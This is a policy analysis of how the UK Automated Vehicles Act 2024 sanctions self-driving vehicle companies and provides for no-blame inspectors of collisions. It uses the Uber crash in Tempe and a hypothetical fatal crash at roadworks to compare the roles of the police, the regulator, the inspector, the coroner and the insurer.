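| Redress and compliance orders (24) | Kept, as redress notices and compliance notices |
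| Suspension (24) | Kept and widened to include suspension during an enquiry |
| Recommending withdrawal (24) | Changed: the Secretary of State can withdraw authorisation directly |
| Restorative conferences (24) | Dropped |
| Published, proportionate approach (25) | Accepted by the Department for Transport as policy |
| Maximum penalty (26) | Kept: ministers must set one in regulations |
| Technical orders to specify results (27) | Changed: a compliance notice may specify a result but can also dictate the steps |
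| Right of appeal (28) | Kept, in Schedule 1 |
| Duty of candour (65) | Kept and extended |

The change to Recommendation 27 matters most to the companies, because section 34 does not prevent the kind of detailed technical instruction that Five AI and Oxbotica feared. Section 35 allows redress for "inconvenience or annoyance" as well as loss and damage, which covers delayed bus passengers. It also counts bodies with statutory functions on the roads as road users, so a council could receive redress.

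Section 8 allows ministers to suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the company's consent after a single traffic infraction, although the Commissions had meant suspension and withdrawal for extreme cases. Ministers can also vary an authorisation, for example by banning a feature from operating at night, and this may often make suspension unnecessary. If they only suspect a problem, they can suspend or temporarily vary the authorisation while they investigate.

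Suspension also means that the person in the driving seat is no longer a user-in-charge and loses the immunity that comes with that role. A suspension can take effect as soon as ministers notify the company. Someone already on the motorway might not know, so the Act obliges ministers to impose requirements that reduce the chance of people unknowingly using a suspended feature.

### How large a penalty?

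In its December 2025 call for evidence, the Department for Transport said the regulator would try advice, warnings and discussion first. If these were not enough, it would choose a sanction based on how serious the incident was, what caused it, and whether similar incidents or rule-breaking by the company had happened before. The department treats a compliance notice as milder than a monetary penalty, although the Commissions listed penalties first. For a minor incident, the company might therefore have to correct the fault but pay no penalty.

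The department set out three ways to cap penalties. The cap could be a percentage of turnover, as in the Gas Act 1986, where the limit is 10%. It could be a fixed sum, such as the £2 million limit for some breaches of the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006. Or it could be whichever of the two is higher, as in data protection law, where the limit is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover. For a fixed cap, the department offered respondents a choice of ranges, from "up to £10m" to "greater than £25m". The ranges for holders of passenger service permits were much lower. The lowest was up to £20,000 and the highest was more than £1 million.

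The third method looks the most suitable for this industry. A limit based on a percentage of turnover would allow little or no penalty for a developer that has not yet sold anything, and a £10 million limit would hardly deter one of the largest technology companies. The size of a turnover-based limit also depends on whose turnover counts. A robotaxi firm new to London may have almost no British revenue but a very rich parent company. The Act allows the regulations to include the turnover of connected companies, and the department has asked whether to count worldwide turnover or only that in the United Kingdom.

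The department argued that a clear maximum would show companies what non-compliance could cost and help them plan. It might also lead a company to decide that it would rather pay the penalty than comply. The Act partly addresses this by letting ministers add a sum for each day that a company ignores a notice or breaches a requirement. Those daily sums will also have a maximum, which the department has not yet chosen. A company cannot receive both a monetary penalty and a conviction under section 24 or 25 for the same conduct, so in a candour case the authorities would have to decide which to pursue.

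The Welsh Government (2025), which publicised the call for evidence in Wales, lists the responses as under review.

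## Why should serious collisions be investigated separately and without blame?

In Recommendation 32, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission proposed an independent unit to investigate serious, complex and high-profile collisions involving self-driving vehicles. The unit would look for causes and recommend improvements without deciding who was at fault. It would be separate from the in-use regulator, which could act on the unit's reports.

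### What happens after a crash now

Britain has specialist branches that investigate accidents in the air, on the railways and at sea without allocating blame, but none for the roads, where far more people die. In their first consultation paper, in November 2018, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission reported 1,720 road deaths in Great Britain in the year to September 2017. No passenger had died in a train collision since 2007, and there had been no fatal accidents involving large passenger aircraft, either in the UK or with UK-registered airlines, since 1999.

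The police investigate road collisions mainly to find out whether someone has committed an offence. Coroners establish the cause of death and can suggest safety improvements, but nobody has to adopt them. In Scotland, the procurator fiscal, the public prosecutor, may hold a fatal accident inquiry.

Successive governments had rejected a road investigation branch. They argued that the police and coroners had long experience, that there were too many collisions in too many places for another organisation to cover, and that only the police could get to the scene quickly and close a motorway. The RAC Foundation agreed in 2017 that investigating every injury would probably be impractical. It suggested analysing data on many collisions to find patterns, and investigating only a sample in depth. In June 2018 the government gave it £480,000 to try this with police forces.

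In their 2018 paper, the Commissions asked whether self-driving vehicles needed an investigation branch or the police should have specialist help, and opinions were mixed. By December 2020 the Commissions had chosen a specialist unit. Their third consultation paper proposed that the unit should analyse data on collisions involving self-driving vehicles, investigate the worst or most complex ones, and make recommendations without allocating blame.

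### What a separate unit could add

Self-driving vehicles are likely to fail in ways that police officers and coroners have not seen before. The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation thought it impractical for about 50 police forces each to maintain the necessary expertise. CertiCAV, a project on assuring the safety of these vehicles, expected that the large amount of data they record would make it easier for the police to establish what had happened, but that working out why would require knowledge of robotics, artificial intelligence and complex software.

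The Commissions also wanted investigators to examine possible causes outside the normal scope of a road collision inquiry, including how a company manages safety and how people use the vehicle's controls.

A national unit could also find patterns across cases. Police Scotland, in its response to the 2018 paper, called an investigation branch essential for following a single software fault across a whole fleet, according to the Law Commissions' analysis. A company might find such a fault in its own records, but it would be less likely to discover that the same road layout had confused its competitors' vehicles, an example Oxbotica gave. This seems the best argument for a national unit, because giving each police force more training would not bring the cases together.

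People may also speak more freely if the investigator is not trying to blame them. Pinsent Masons thought that manufacturers and developers might then be more willing to share data. The 2018 paper cited work by Christopher Hodges and Ruth Steinholtz, who saw this openness as one of the main benefits of investigation branches in other industries. It may be harder to achieve with self-driving companies, which are competing to bring a new product to market and have not had the decades that airlines and railways had to build up trust in their investigators.

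Of the 82 respondents to the question in the third consultation, 67 (82%) supported the unit, four opposed it and 11 gave other answers. Supporters disagreed about how much it should investigate, according to the Law Commissions' full analysis. The SMMT wanted it to investigate only the most serious, complex or high-profile collisions, to avoid overlapping with the police and the regulator. The engineering firm HORIBA MIRA thought that a series of minor collisions might matter more if it revealed a risk to many people. Cycling UK wanted the unit to investigate every collision and near miss, starting while there were still few enough to manage.

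### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and intervene. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened an inquiry the next day and published its final report in November 2019.

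The NTSB found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Its software kept reclassifying her, and each time discarded the record of her movements that it needed to predict her path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. It had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to prevent false alarms, and switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

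The employee had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. A no-blame report can therefore still describe what an individual did wrong. But the NTSB also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of test drivers, as well as Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and it made recommendations to the company and to state and federal authorities.

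The criminal case was much narrower. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the employee, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Because the case was about her conduct, the court did not have to establish why the software had kept misclassifying a pedestrian.

The Commissions cited an RAC Foundation report that used the Tempe collision to show that crashes are "systemic and multicausal in nature". They took the NTSB as a model because it investigates only selected road accidents that have wider lessons for safety. It can also investigate without waiting for a death. In January 2026, for example, it opened an inquiry into Waymo robotaxis that had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas.

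### The objections

The four opponents mostly argued that the police could already do the job. Andrew Cox of Lincolnshire Constabulary said that forces had dedicated teams for fatal and complex collisions, and that local teams could quickly secure evidence and look after the injured and their families. He considered another tier unnecessary. The Institute of Highway Engineers thought that a separate unit would need to take witness statements, under caution if necessary, and so would in effect be a police force. It preferred a central team that chief constables controlled.

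These are good reasons for the police to keep going to the scene, and the Metropolitan Police added that officers at collisions often uncover unrelated crimes. But none of this rules out a second inquiry into the causes. The police caution people so that prosecutors can use their answers in court, while a no-blame investigator wants the answers in order to find out what caused the collision. The law firm Burges Salmon pointed out that a road investigation branch was meant to work alongside the police, as the branches for other kinds of transport do.

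Cost is a more serious difficulty. The SMMT said in response to the 2018 paper that a new branch would be expensive and might duplicate police work. The Metropolitan Police, which cautiously supported a specialist body, warned that covering the whole country day and night would be hugely expensive. The Commissions replied that the unit would not attend every collision, but would keep a central database and investigate a few cases in depth. Similarly, Sweden's accident investigators generally take on a road accident only if it killed several people, caused serious damage or offers important lessons. In July 2021 the Commissions described their proposal as a "small specialist investigation unit". Even a small unit needs expensive specialists, however, and they might have few cases while there are few self-driving vehicles.

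Driverless Futures?, a research project on how to govern self-driving vehicles, argued that no-blame cultures work in highly regulated industries with established technology, but that avoiding blame could look like "organised irresponsibility" when companies are still testing prototypes in public under few rules. Injured people may want redress, and other parts of the legal system should still consider who was responsible.

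This matters more for self-driving vehicles than for aircraft, because the user-in-charge is immune and most company failures would lead only to civil sanctions. After a death, the family might see an investigation that blames no one, and no prosecution. But abolishing the investigation would not make anyone else liable to prosecution, and prosecutors could still charge a company that had hidden safety information, so the family's complaint would be with the rest of the system. Because Parliament dropped the restorative conferences, a thorough public report would matter even more to the family.

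Companies may also not be fully open while a regulator can still punish them. The SMMT asked whether the unit could advise the regulator to increase or reduce a sanction. The joint report did not answer this directly, but said that the regulator could use the unit's recommendations to improve safety. Suppose an engineer tells investigators that a recent update made the cars worse at detecting cyclists. The law could prevent the regulator from using the engineer's words, but the regulator could hardly ignore the fault. A no-blame inquiry can therefore protect people who speak frankly better than it can protect their company.

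### One branch for all road collisions

In October 2021, while the Commissions were finishing their report, the Department for Transport consulted on creating a Road Collision Investigation Branch, which would cover ordinary vehicles as well. The Commissions did not assign their proposed work to this branch because it might never be created. But they said that if the government did create it, it should also investigate self-driving vehicles to avoid duplication, since most early collisions involving a self-driving vehicle were likely to involve a conventional one too.

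A single branch could also have its specialists work on ordinary collisions when there were no self-driving cases, and it could investigate crashes involving driver assistance. The road safety charity Brake argued that police inquiries usually focus on whether the driver was to blame and pay less attention to what the vehicle could do.

In June 2022 the government announced that it would set up the branch, by then called the Road Safety Investigation Branch. It planned to legislate for this in a Transport Bill, which it never introduced. The Automated Vehicles Act provided for investigators, but only for self-driving vehicles. In January 2026 the present government revived the plan for a wider branch in its road safety strategy, promising that the branch would analyse data to find patterns in collisions across Great Britain.

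Britain could therefore end up with two sets of investigators, which the Commissions hoped to avoid. The Act leaves room for a solution because it provides for individual inspectors without specifying which organisation they must belong to. If the new branch employs civil servants, the Secretary of State could appoint some of them as inspectors.

### The inspectors

Part 3 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which is not yet in force, requires the Secretary of State to appoint at least one inspector of automated vehicle incidents. Under section 61, the inspectors' main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of harm from authorised automated vehicles. That purpose does not include establishing blame or liability.

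The inspectors' remit is wider than the one in Recommendation 32. Under section 62, an inspector may investigate any incident on a road that arises from the presence of an authorised automated vehicle and causes, or could cause, damage to people or property. This includes near misses, as Cycling UK wanted, and crashes in which the automated vehicle hit nothing, such as one where a motorcyclist swerved to avoid a robotaxi that had stopped in the road. But inspectors do not have to investigate any particular incident, even a fatal one, and ministers can exclude categories of incident by regulation.

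Because these powers cover only "authorised" vehicles, an inspector could not use them after a crash like the one in Tempe if the car was an unauthorised test vehicle, or after a crash involving the robotaxis now carrying passengers in London. If the first deaths involving a new system happened during testing, the police and coroners would be left to investigate them.

For incidents within their remit, inspectors have strong powers. They can:

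- require anyone to provide information or objects, or to leave evidence untouched;
- enter and search premises, operate computers there and seize items if making a record would not be enough;
- stop or redirect traffic and pedestrians.

Inspectors need a warrant to search premises unless the matter is urgent and waiting for a warrant or consent would undermine the investigation. They can use reasonable force only if a police officer is with them. It is an offence to obstruct an inspector or to knowingly or recklessly give one false information. The inspectors would therefore not have to rely on companies being open, although they might not know what to ask for unless someone told them.

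Section 68 deals with reports of findings and section 73 with protecting information. The ban on establishing blame in sections 61 and 62 applies only to the inspector, so a claimant's lawyer may use the same report to argue that someone was at fault. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the Court of Appeal allowed the family of a passenger killed in a light aircraft to rely on the official no-blame report as evidence in their claim.

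The inspectors' independence is less secure than the Commissions' wording suggested. They must be civil servants, and the Secretary of State decides their terms and can make regulations about how they work. A senior inspector, not the minister, directs the others, but sections 60 to 62 do not expressly guarantee independence. The existing air, rail and marine branches are also part of the Department for Transport. The 2018 paper noted that people consider these branches largely independent because nobody interferes in their investigations.

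The Secretary of State has more at stake here because they authorise the vehicles, supervise them and impose sanctions. An inspector might conclude that a vehicle should never have been authorised, and so have to criticise their own department's decision. The NTSB does not have this problem because it is independent of the US Department of Transportation. Publishing reports in full and without ministers' approval would help, as would a public reply to each recommendation.

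### One death, five inquiries

Suppose a car driving itself through roadworks in an English town hits and kills a pedestrian. Contractors had moved the crossing a few metres that morning. The person in the driving seat grabbed the wheel a second before the impact.

The police arrive first, close the road and preserve the evidence. They need to know exactly when the user-in-charge took control, because that person's immunity ended then. They also check whether the user-in-charge was fit to drive and whether anyone had tampered with the signs. Under the Act, someone could face 14 years in prison if they commit the existing offence of causing danger to road users and so cause a self-driving vehicle to commit a traffic infraction that kills a person.

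Once it is clear that the ADS was driving until the last second, the regulator demands the company's data and may suspend the feature while it enquires. The inspector wants to know why the car did not predict a pedestrian there. The inspector can also demand information from other developers, and asks how their vehicles handle temporary crossings. If several have had near misses, the inspector might recommend that contractors mark these crossings differently, which no sanction against one company could achieve.

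| Who | What they want to establish | What they may share |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Whether anyone committed an offence | Ministers can require them to report incidents to the regulator; section 71 covers reports to inspectors |
| In-use regulator | Whether the car broke traffic rules and is still safe enough | Section 42 restricts passing on what the company supplied, unless regulations or another law allow it |
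| Inspector | What caused the death and how to prevent another | Findings, under section 68; section 73 covers the protection of information |
| Coroner | Who died, and how | Conclusions at a public inquest, and recommendations that are not binding |
| Insurer | Whether the car was driving itself, and then who should bear the cost | Its own findings, subject to data protection and confidentiality |

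After paying the family, the insurer may try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer, which requires evidence of fault. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, the insurers' research centre, wanted the unit to share its findings with selected parties, because insurers carry out many collision investigations themselves. But companies may be less open with an inspector if they expect the evidence to reach an insurer preparing to sue them. Sharing the conclusions but not the interviews would be a reasonable compromise.

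The five inquiries could also interfere with one another. The regulator may want the company to correct the software in every car immediately, while the inspector and the police need an exact copy of the version that was running during the collision. The investigators also have only one damaged car to examine. Dean Hatton of the National Police Chiefs' Council expected the police to keep cases that needed a criminal or coronial investigation, and worried about creating a hierarchy of investigators. Before the first death, the agencies will need to agree on who keeps the car, who copies its data and who speaks to the family.
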